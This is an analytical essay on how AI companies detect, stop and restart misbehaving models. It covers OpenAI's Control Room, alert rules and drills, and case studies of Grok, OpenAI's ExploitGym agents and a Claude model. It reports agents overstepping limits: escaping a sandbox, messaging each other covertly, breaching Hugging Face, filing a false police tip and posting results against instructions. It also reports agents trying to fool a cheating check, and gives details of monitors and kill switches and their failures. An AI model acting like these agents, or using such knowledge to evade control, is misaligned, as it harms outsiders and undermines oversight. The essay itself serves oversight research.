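Stopping a model also doesn't reverse what it has already done. When OpenAI's long-running model posted its results to a public GitHub project against instructions, the company quickly closed the submission. But other participants had already seen it, and OpenAI lists six later record-setting entries that cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The results were only a faster way to train a small language model, but a leaked password would have been just as hard to take back.

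### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide by themselves how to act on a Risk Report. But they need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to the risk other developers' models already pose. The extra check is sensible because a developer can easily overstate the argument that its competitors' models are just as dangerous. The policy does not require this approval for a pause, so the two executives can stop a model without it.

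It is less clear what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. The officer's duties include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions", so the officer could presumably block a new release by withholding approval. But keeping a model in service may not require a new decision, and the policy does not explicitly let the officer withdraw a model over the chief executive's objection.

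Other employees can report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish. They can choose between the officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. A complaint about the officer also goes to a board member. Anthropic must investigate promptly and inform the board if it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk. Because the process covers breaches of the policy, it is less useful when a model looks dangerous but everyone has followed the rules.

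At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, so its experts can propose an expensive pause without defending its effect on revenue. However, leadership can reject their advice, and both groups need time to meet. If the advisers took three hours and leadership took two, an agent sending 200 fraudulent emails a minute would send 60,000 before leadership decided.

For work inside the company, OpenAI has given some of the power to stop a model to the teams closest to the problem. Its August announcement set a 30-minute target for raising an alert. The most serious alerts are for likely violations of a critical security boundary, and for these the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are "expected to pause the activity" unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

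This rule is much stronger than the duty to review safeguards in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because it requires a pause when an investigation is inconclusive. It would be stronger still if it named one person to decide when the three teams disagree. The rule also applies to training, testing and internal use, where a mistaken pause delays OpenAI's work but doesn't interrupt service to customers such as hospitals.

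### Stopping first and explaining later

A company can let the engineer on duty stop a public service before consulting anyone. The engineer is awake and has the logs open, while the chief executive may need an hour to understand the problem. But a tired or inexperienced engineer could shut down a service that thousands of businesses need.

The company can limit that risk by matching her authority to how much harm a mistake could do. She might be allowed to block a tool or suspend an account at any time, but to withdraw the whole model only after specific events. A senior colleague then reviews the stop within, say, 12 hours. The rule has to specify what happens if nobody does the review. The safer default is for the stop to continue, because otherwise a missed review could put a dangerous model back into use.

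The engineer also has to believe she can use this authority. If she stops a service for 40 minutes over a false alert and her manager mentions the lost revenue in her next appraisal, her colleagues will probably wait for permission next time. The company should promise in writing not to punish anyone for a reasonable stop that turns out unnecessary, but it should still investigate why the alert was wrong.

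### Automatic stops

An automatic stop avoids the wait for a person, but it can fail. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent in training that found a gap in its network restrictions on September 20 and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

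The alert was probably of the most serious kind, since the agent had reached the internet. If so, the run continued for about two hours past OpenAI's 30-minute limit. Monitoring worked well, but the process for stopping a run after an alert failed.

In November, OpenAI described a central system for stopping research work. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) that the monitoring system sends the Control Room the identification number of the job to be stopped. The next time that job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The delay arises because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to reduce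 the delay to zero.

日本時事新聞 notes that this design saves researchers from building a stop button into every program they write. The system also "fails closed" for frontier research. If the Control Room breaks, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the models stop producing output until it works again, so an agent can't escape control by disabling the Control Room.

A 35-second delay matters more when many agents are running. 日本時事新聞 mentions that OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in fluid mathematics. Together, that many agents can do about 97 hours of work in 35 seconds. The 35 seconds also start with the decision, so they don't include the time before an alert or the time people spend discussing it. A program that an agent has already launched on another machine may keep running after the agent stops, because it no longer needs the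 model.

Automatic stops work best when the signal is a plain fact. For example, OpenAI's account in *Managing frontier AI risk*, also reported by 日本時事新聞, describes a system that pages the security team and stops the job if monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet. A rise in complaints is a much less suitable trigger, because a competitor or pranksters could shut the service down by complaining.

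Failing closed is also harder to justify for public services. If a control system is unavailable 0.1% of the time, the models it controls are off for nearly nine hours a year, which researchers can tolerate but an ambulance service can't. One compromise is to fail closed only for the most dangerous tools, so that an agent can't run code but can still answer questions. OpenAI has a separate, more centralised arrangement for taking down models in its public services, according to 凤凰网.

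### Politicians and courts

Some American politicians want someone outside the company to have the power to stop a model, or at least want the law to require a working kill switch. Stan describes a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would let the secretary of homeland security order a dangerous system to slow down or shut down. A bill by Senator John Kennedy would leave the switch with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. That month, California Governor Newsom ordered officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works.

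A switch may be harder to build than these proposals suggest. Large models run in many data centres, which engineers have designed so that no single failure can stop the service, and the developer may not control all of them. But Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in one evening shows that a developer can cut off its customers quickly. Stolen copies and copies that run on a partner's machines are harder to stop.

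Courts may also be able to stop a model. Claims Journal reported that nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026. The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

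The plaintiffs may be able to use those warnings to show that the danger is serious, but they still have to persuade a judge that developing the models is an unfair business practice. The suit also concerns future development, so every released model might stay in service even if the plaintiffs win. Executives may also give fewer candid warnings if those warnings become evidence against them.

### What nuclear plants fix in advance

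Nuclear plants offer a good example of a written rule because their operators agree on repair deadlines before anything breaks. In the United States, a reactor's licence includes "limiting conditions for operation", which list the safety equipment that must work while the reactor is running. Each condition has a time limit for repairs.

For example, a nuclear plant has emergency diesel generators to power its cooling systems if it loses electricity from the grid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors are written for plants with two. If one fails, the operators have 72 hours to restore it. If both fail, they have 2 hours to restore one. If they miss either deadline, they must stop the nuclear reaction within 6 hours and bring the reactor to a cold shutdown within 36.

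Another rule covers combinations of failures that nobody listed. Reactor operators have one hour to start preparing for a shutdown and must stop the reaction within seven hours of discovering the problem. An AI company could likewise make an orderly stop the default when a safeguard isn't working and no written trigger fits the situation.

These rules apply to the safety equipment, which is their most useful feature because nobody has to wait for an accident or estimate the chance of one. An AI agent's equivalent equipment is its monitor, its filters, its stop switch and the older version ready to take over. A company could give itself four hours to repair a monitor that covers less than 99% of sessions, and 15 minutes if it covers less than half. If the company missed either deadline, it would have to turn off the agent's tools.

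The rules also require regular tests, so operators start each diesel generator about once a month. Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months before the company noticed. A monthly test request on every platform would probably have revealed the gap within a few weeks.

The comparison fails in several ways. Engineers understand what a diesel generator does and can estimate how much the risk rises when it is out of service. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make equally rigorous safety arguments for AI because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". Unlike a generator, an AI agent may also look for ways around the rules.

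The time limits don't transfer well either. A reactor with one broken generator is usually safe unless something else goes wrong, so 72 hours can be reasonable. An agent whose monitor has failed may already be causing damage, so the company should set its deadlines by how quickly its own model could do harm.

The biggest difference is in enforcement. A plant's owner can get more time, but must first justify it to a regulator. For example, the commission has approved 14 days for a broken generator at some reactors. An AI company can usually change its internal deadlines by itself, though if it publishes them, outsiders can at least see when it extends them.

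### When the model comes back

Before a stopped model returns, the company should find the cause, test the correction, and have someone who didn't order the stop approve the restart. It should then restore access in stages. OpenAI followed much of this sequence with its long-running model. After pausing access, it found that the model became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them better. It then tested its new safeguards on replayed failures, restored limited access, and reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks.

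Replaying failures is a good way to test a correction, but one replay of each is weak evidence. OpenAI notes that a replayed session may not go wrong the same way again, because of randomness and because engineers can't exactly recreate the original environment. Suppose an uncorrected model repeats a mistake in 30% of replays. It has a 17% chance of getting through five replays without the mistake, so engineers could easily credit a correction that did nothing. With 20 replays, that chance falls below 0.1%.

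Engineers can sometimes block a model's escape route without changing its tendency to look for one. 日本時事新聞 reported that after the September incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers of its network. But OpenAI decided never to resume training the model that had got out. It seems reasonable to treat that model more strictly than those that returned behind better barriers, because it had defeated the earlier ones.

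A staged return only helps if each stage lasts long enough to reveal the fault. Suppose an assistant handles 200,000 sessions a day and used to fail in 1 of every 10,000. By the rule of three, n sessions without a failure suggest a failure rate below 3/n, so the company needs about 30,000 clean sessions to show that the rate has fallen. If it starts with 1% of sessions, that takes 15 days. Many companies would move to the next stage after a day or two, when a clean record would still be weak evidence that the rate had fallen.

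The company can also choose who gets access first. When OpenAI moved its paused research into more secure environments, it gave priority to work on safety and alignment. A public model could return first to customers who have a person checking the model's work, since they are more likely to notice a mistake before it does damage.

Someone who was not closely involved in the incident should approve the restart, because the people closest to it have reasons to misjudge it. The engineers who made the correction want it to have worked, the product manager wants customers back, and the person who ordered the stop may be reluctant to admit that it is no longer necessary. All of them should give evidence, but none should make the decision. Neither company's published rules require this separation. In its account of the long-running model, OpenAI wrote only that "we concluded" that limited access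 could resume.

If engineers can't find the cause of an incident, the company should not bring the model back just because customers are impatient. It can restore the parts of the service that couldn't have caused the incident, or use another model instead. Setting a date to review the stop is useful, as long as the model doesn't return automatically on that date.

### Rehearsing a stop

A company can't be sure it can stop a model until it has tried. The simplest rehearsal is a discussion in which staff go through an invented incident and decide what each would do. This quickly shows whether two people each think the other is in charge, but it doesn't test the technical means of stopping the model.

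In a proper drill, someone outside the response team sends a staged harmful request through the real system without warning the engineer on duty. The company should then record separately how long the alert takes to appear, the engineer takes to respond, and the last copy of the model takes to stop. In OpenAI's September incident, the alert and the response together took about 15 minutes, so a target for those two steps alone would have made the process look healthy.

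Suppose a company runs a drill at three on a Sunday morning and stops an agent in all its own data centres within a minute. A copy that a partner runs for a bank keeps going for 50 minutes because the partner's contact is on holiday. The main switch works, but the drill has revealed a serious problem. The company should also switch off the control system itself to check that the agent fails closed, and load the older version to make sure it still runs.

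OpenAI regularly has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research environments, according to 日本時事新聞. This tests the barriers, but a company also needs to practise its response for when a model gets through them. Full drills can disrupt customers, so most drills can use a small share of traffic or a separate copy of the service. The company should still test the real off switch about once a year, when traffic is low and after telling the customers who would be in danger without the service.

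### A trigger for an invented agent

Suppose a company runs an agent that pays invoices for 6,000 small businesses. It makes about 40,000 payments a day, of which customers normally dispute about four. About 900 of the businesses also use it to pay wages. The company's trigger could fit on one page:

1. If the agent tries to pay an account that nobody has approved, the payment system blocks the payment, freezes the agent's access to that customer's money and pages the duty engineer.
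2. The engineer has 20 minutes to show that the alert is false. If she can't, she switches off payments for all customers. She needs nobody's permission, and the company will not penalise her if a stop she ordered in good faith proves unnecessary.
3. She also switches off payments if customers dispute 12 or more in one day. At the normal rate, this would happen by chance about once every three years.
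4. While payments are off, the agent still prepares them and customers approve each one themselves. Staff help the businesses that pay wages through the agent, starting with those whose payday is closest.
5. If the agent makes a payment after the switch-off, or alters its own logs, the engineer withdraws it completely.
6. If monitoring covers less than 99% of the agent's sessions, the engineer has four hours to restore it. After that she switches off payments, even if nobody has reported any harm.
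7. The head of safety reviews every stop within 12 hours. If she misses the deadline, the stop continues. The chief executive can extend a stop but cannot end one early.
8. Before payments resume, engineers must identify the cause and replay each failure 60 times with the correction in place. One repeat means that the correction has failed. Sixty clean replays put the failure rate in that situation below about 5%.
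9. The chief risk officer, who neither orders stops nor manages the product, approves the restart. Payments return for 2% of customers for a week, then 20% for a week, then everyone. If the fault recurs, the engineer switches them off again.
10. If engineers haven't found the cause after 30 days, payments stay off and the chief risk officer decides whether to replace the model or end the feature.
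11. Every three months, someone outside the team stages an unapproved payment without warning the duty engineer. Payments must stop within two minutes of her command, including on partners' machines. If they don't, the company has 24 hours to repair the switch or turn payments off until it works.

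## What happened when real warnings came

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules contain nothing as complete as the trigger for the invoice agent, so both companies have had to improvise much of their response to real warnings. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough public detail to compare. Two concern Grok, a chatbot that anyone could use on the social network X. The other two concern agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing internally, though both incidents affected outsiders. Each account below covers what the first sign was, who saw it, how long the company took to act, what it did, whether a written trigger required it, and what allowed a return to use.

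### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X that replies when users mention it. On July 8, 2025, the account praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. Because the posts were public, users were among the first to see the problem.

xAI published an explanation four days later. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to the code behind the account had accidentally brought back some old instructions. They told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and began to investigate. The instructions stayed active for 16 hours in all, until xAI stopped the account from replying in text. The company also deleted offensive posts.

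Sixteen hours is fast compared with the other cases, but xAI could have been faster. In May 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions and promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Two months later, staff noticed the bad replies in the morning but left the account running into the afternoon.

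No published rule required xAI to stop the account. Its safety framework was still a draft and dealt mainly with catastrophic dangers such as weapons of mass destruction. xAI brought the account back after about four days, once engineers had removed the old instructions and reorganised the code, but it had not announced beforehand what conditions had to be met. It launched a new model, Grok 4, on July 9. That was defensible if the fault lay entirely in the instructions, as xAI later concluded, but the company had only about a day before the launch to establish this.

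Governments reacted quickly but had little effect. On July 9, a Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts, and Poland's digital minister said he would report xAI to the European Commission. xAI had already turned off Grok's replies.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, X gave users an easy way to edit other people's pictures with Grok. Many asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and it often posted the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

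Some of the first complaints came from women in the pictures. On January 2, India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about the problem. The same day, the Grok account posted that there had been lapses in its safeguards. The model writes that account's posts, so this was not necessarily a statement by the company.

X first restricted the tool on January 9, when it limited image generation through the account to paying subscribers. Fewer people could make the images, but subscribers still could, and other users could go to the separate Grok app. Twelve days after the Indian order, on January 14, X announced that it would stop everyone from using the account to edit real people into revealing clothes. The company could have switched off all editing of photos of people on January 2 and restored it once a filter was ready, with little inconvenience to people who used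 the tool innocently.

The new filter did not solve the whole problem. When Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot that month, it produced sexualised images in 45 of their first 55 attempts, even when they said the people in the photos had not consented.

Regulators put much more pressure on xAI this time. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on January 12. California's attorney general opened one on January 14 and two days later ordered xAI to stop making and distributing such images. The European Commission opened an investigation on January 26. Malaysia restored access on January 23 and Indonesia on February 1, after X described its new safeguards. Indonesia set conditions for the return and kept the option of blocking Grok again, so in this case an outside authority decided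 when the service was fit to return.

By then xAI had a final safety framework, which provided for temporarily shutting down a system if running it would make a catastrophe materially more likely. Millions of degrading images do not count as a catastrophe in that sense, so the clause did not apply. X also had rules against sexual images made without consent, but they covered which posts to delete and did not require anyone to turn off the tool that produced the images.

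### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents caused the most serious of the four incidents during ExploitGym, an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to measure what the models could do. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and offline, but they found a way to use a shared internal service for downloading software to leave one another messages and reach the internet.

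Staff had several chances to stop the agents before they attacked anyone outside the company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and going online as early as late May. But the leaders who handled the later security incidents did not know about the board or understand its importance.

On June 27, a security monitor raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the software service both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. They may have thought that scanning a network was normal in a hacking test, but the message board should have been harder to dismiss as normal.

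The agents overloaded the service, which failed on July 4. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and built a new copy. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight UTC on July 8. The engineers had closed the escape routes they knew about, but the agents were just as likely to look for another. A staged return, with a few agents under close observation for the first day, might well have revealed this.

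Between July 11 and July 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes how Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, another security alert led OpenAI to stop the active ExploitGym runs. The next day, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

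It took longer to stop every copy of the main model involved. By July 23, staff had reported that all work using that family of models had stopped, but they later found one more version and shut it down on July 29, ten days after the alert. An unannounced drill might have shown earlier that OpenAI couldn't quickly find everything it needed to stop.

### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Most had already worked out how to produce the test's answers and were trying to learn how the scoring system would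 check for cheating so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scoring system didn't include the check they were trying to evade, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR said the text identified every removal that was important to the conclusions. METR also acknowledged that it had considered whether the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced some of its edits.

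The more serious limitation is that the investigation did not cover OpenAI's response. METR did not examine why staff let the run continue on June 27 or whether the restart on July 7 was reasonable, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of those decisions. OpenAI is unusually frank about the missed warnings, but it chose which of its internal discussions to describe.

OpenAI also ran its newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, on the old records. It found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had not used them during the original tests because, Constantin reported, it had underestimated what the model could do. The estimate may be optimistic, since engineers had improved the monitors using what they learned from the incident. A better monitor also would not have been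 enough if staff had responded as they did in June, when they received an alert, found the message board and let the run continue.

### The training pause and its cost

After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 26, while researchers used smaller runs to gather evidence about the models' behaviour. OpenAI kept existing products available, which was sensible because the incident had exposed a problem in the research environment, and the agents had been running without the protections that customers' models have. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software made a model over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure.

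It is hard to say how much of the pause a written rule required. Axios reported that OpenAI's framework required it to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, but that requirement followed from Astra's possible Critical rating. The framework did not specify what to do if a model under test broke into another company. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), though in its own announcement it gave both the incident and Astra as reasons. The immediate response to the break-in, at least, seems to have been improvised.

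According to OpenAI, the new monitoring's overhead of about 20% applies only to the work it monitors. If a company monitored half of its models' work at that rate, the total computing for running models would rise by about 10%. Still, the monitoring is a continuing expense, unlike the investigation, for which experts told Forlini that the computing alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

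As other research gradually resumed, OpenAI kept ExploitGym switched off and did not let even lower-risk cyber tests restart automatically. The condition for restarting the largest training run was "more evidence of alignment", but OpenAI published no standard for how much would be enough. In August, the company was still working out which behaviours staff must escalate and who could stop or restart the affected work. It would have been much better to settle these questions before June 27.

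### California's lawsuit

Some state officials were not satisfied with OpenAI's changes. A group of 15 states demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued OpenAI on November 16, about four months after the break-in.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, and that it misled people about its safety practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He also pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident.

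*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The warnings in May and June make it hard to argue that nobody could have expected the agents to get online. It's less clear that staff should have expected an attack on another company. In late May, agents in an unrelated run had used other people's exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face, which helps Bonta's case if staff knew about it then. If they found out only during the later investigation, he would have to argue that they should have been looking.

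The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, both much older than the state's rules for frontier AI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each proven violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm. If the court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, but it would be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer who had read a misleading promise.

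A court order could matter more than the money. If a judge required OpenAI to stop any test in which an agent went online without permission, the state could enforce that trigger. European reporting rules may be less useful here because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes, they may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach.

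### Claude's false police tip

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic on October 9, 2026, described a wider set of incidents beyond the break-ins found in a search of old test records. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed restrictions on data and browsing. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency involved, briefed the White House, and judged that the incidents had done very little harm.

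Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it used a Philadelphia police form to submit a tip from an invented witness. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms in general. The police system marked the tip as spam, and detectives never investigated it.

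CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7. That was 81 days after the model sent it, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If the police had treated the tip as real, detectives might have questioned an innocent person. A spam filter that Anthropic did not control did much to prevent that harm.

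A monitor that Anthropic announced in August might not have caught the tip either. Anthropic built it to detect a model that tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. But Haiku 4.5 had permission to use the internet and was working roughly as instructed, so there was no escape to detect. A suitable trigger would have needed to cover what the model sent to strangers, as well as how it got online.

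By October 9, Anthropic had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Access will return when the company confirms that its monitors "reliably catch behaviors like these". This is a clearer return condition than OpenAI gave for its largest training run, although Anthropic did not publish a success rate or say who would confirm it. The suspension also makes safety research harder, because an agent may recognise a test more easily if it can't reach real websites.

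Anthropic had already responded to its summer incidents by pausing some training and moving staff to security work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that each team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its normal work. Anthropic's scaling policy leaves such pauses to the company's discretion, and it did not require the training pause or the suspension of internet access.

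### How long each response took

The table separates the time before the developer noticed a problem from the time it then took to act. The delays are approximate where the exact day is uncertain.

| Case | Setting | Conduct began | Developer noticed | Restriction | Delay after noticing | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Public product | July 7, 2025, 11 p.m. | Morning of July 8 | Text replies off, July 8 | Hours | 16 hours |
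| Grok's sexualised images | Public product | Late December 2025 | January 2, 2026, at the latest | Paying users only, January 9; edits blocked, January 14 | At least 7 and 12 days | About 2 and 3 weeks |
| Hugging Face break-in | Internal testing | First message between agents, May 12, 2026 | About May 26 | ExploitGym runs stopped, July 19 | About 54 days | 68 days |
| False police tip | Internal testing | July 18, 2026 | By October 7 | Live internet access suspended by October 9 | Not published | Up to 83 days |

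Most of Anthropic's delay seems to have happened because nobody knew about the tip. Most of OpenAI's delay came after somebody had noticed, including the 22 days that followed the June 27 alert. Better detection would have helped Anthropic, but OpenAI also needed a rule requiring a decision after an alert.

### Written triggers and improvised decisions

None of the four developers followed a complete written trigger, so these cases can't show how well one works in practice. They do suggest that improvising can work when a recent change caused the trouble and staff can undo it. That let xAI turn off Grok's replies within a day, and OpenAI did much the same with GPT-4o. The agents in ExploitGym were harder to deal with because there was no bad update to remove, the signs reached different teams over several weeks, and each sign looked less alarming by itself.

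Publicity doesn't guarantee a fast response. Grok's sexualised images were at least as visible as its antisemitic posts, but xAI took much longer to restrict them. Perhaps it was easier to stop an account from posting when it was embarrassing the company than to remove a feature the company had just launched. On the first day, Grok would have crossed a written threshold such as ten confirmed images of real people undressed without consent.

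The June 27 alert is the best evidence for a written trigger. A rule that staff must stop any test in which agents communicate or go online without permission would have applied that day, and probably a month earlier. Staff could have followed it without predicting an attack on Hugging Face. Suppose stopping the run would have cost $100,000 in lost work, and a serious incident would have cost $4 million, the lowest estimate for the computing used in the investigation. Stopping would then have been worthwhile if the chance of a serious incident was above 2.5%.

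The comparison with Astra also suggests that written rules help companies respond quickly. OpenAI had a written category for models with Critical hacking ability, and it tightened security within a day of concluding that Astra might belong there. But this happened in August, when the whole company was alert to the danger, so the rule wasn't the only reason for the speed. Responses can also be fast without a clear rule, as when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

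A trigger based on the last incident may also miss the next one. After the Hugging Face incident, both companies improved their defences against agents that escape from a test, but the false police tip came from an agent that had permission to be online. A company therefore also needs a general rule for unexpected conduct, such as stopping any agent that affects an outsider in a way its instructions did not clearly allow.

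### The warnings missing from this record

These cases are a biased sample because we only have the ones that people heard about. The most important missing cases are warnings that staff ignored without visible harm. If the agents had given up on July 10, the public would probably never have learned that responders had let an ExploitGym run continue in June. The responders might even have thought their decision was sensible.

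This makes it impossible to calculate how often ignoring a warning leads to harm. If staff let 100 similar runs continue and only one ended in a break-in, a strict trigger would have stopped 99 runs unnecessarily. Preventing the break-in might still justify those stops, but an argument for the trigger has to count them. Successful early stops are also missing from the record, because a company has little to announce when an engineer ends a test and nothing happens.

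Companies may keep even known incidents private. According to Xinhua, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Companies that investigate and publish their failures can look worse than companies that do neither, so the two internal cases don't show that OpenAI and Anthropic are less careful than their competitors.

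METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a larger collection, with 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and used some form of deception. This collection helps only partly, because somebody had to notice and document each of these cases too. To learn how reliable their warnings are, developers would have to record every alert when it arrives, including those they dismiss, and let outsiders check a random sample later.

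## Whether commercial pressure weakens triggers

A rule against letting test agents go online would have ended OpenAI's ExploitGym run in June, but developers usually set their own triggers and can rewrite a rule that becomes too expensive to follow. They earn money only while people use their models, so commercial pressure could weaken a trigger. A developer might raise a threshold as its models approach it, or add an exception for times when competitors are less careful. It might also keep the rule but act more slowly when a popular product is involved, or replace precise wording with vaguer terms so that fewer events clearly require it to act.

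A weakened rule isn't proof of commercial pressure, because companies wrote their early rules with little experience and some of them deserved to go. But the pressure is real. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom" and make AI's risks more acute.

### A security standard narrowed just before it applied

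Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards included protecting a model's weights from theft. On May 14, 2025, the company introduced version 2.2 of its policy, which no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard.

Anthropic regarded the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disagreed in a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He pointed out that the public didn't know how many employees had this kind of access. The exclusion was small if only 20 people had it, but if most of the technical staff did, the change could also weaken protection against outside attackers, because criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account.

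Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard in the same month that it needed to meet it, about 20 months after publishing the first version. This looks more like erosion than learning, although there is a reasonable case for the change. Stopping a trusted engineer who works with the weights every day is much harder than stopping a stranger, and a standard that nobody can meet isn't much use. The harm was probably modest, because the company added many other security controls for Opus 4.

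### Exceptions for less careful competitors

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

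The duty to announce the change is valuable because OpenAI can't use the exception secretly without breaking its own rule. But the requirement to stay more protective than the competitor is weak. If OpenAI's filter stops 99% of attacks and a competitor's stops 60%, OpenAI could drop to 70% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and it depends on OpenAI's own estimate of its marginal risk.

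Estimates of marginal risk can mislead even when every company makes them honestly. Suppose five companies each offer a model that can help with a certain weapon, and a criminal needs only one of them. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would hardly reduce the danger, because four others would still be available. The five marginal risks add up to almost nothing, yet withdrawing all five models would remove this source of danger.

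The argument is also much stronger for misuse than for harm caused by a company's own agents. If OpenAI's agents break into another firm, that firm is harmed just as much even if a competitor's agents might have done the same. There is therefore little reason to include a competitor clause in a trigger for agents that exceed their permissions.

Anthropic had its own exception, which became broader over time. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised that it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger.

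Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards for future models and adds stronger ones if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it started with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors didn't match them. The change matters most when nobody knows exactly what competitors are doing, because that uncertainty now makes weaker safeguards more likely.

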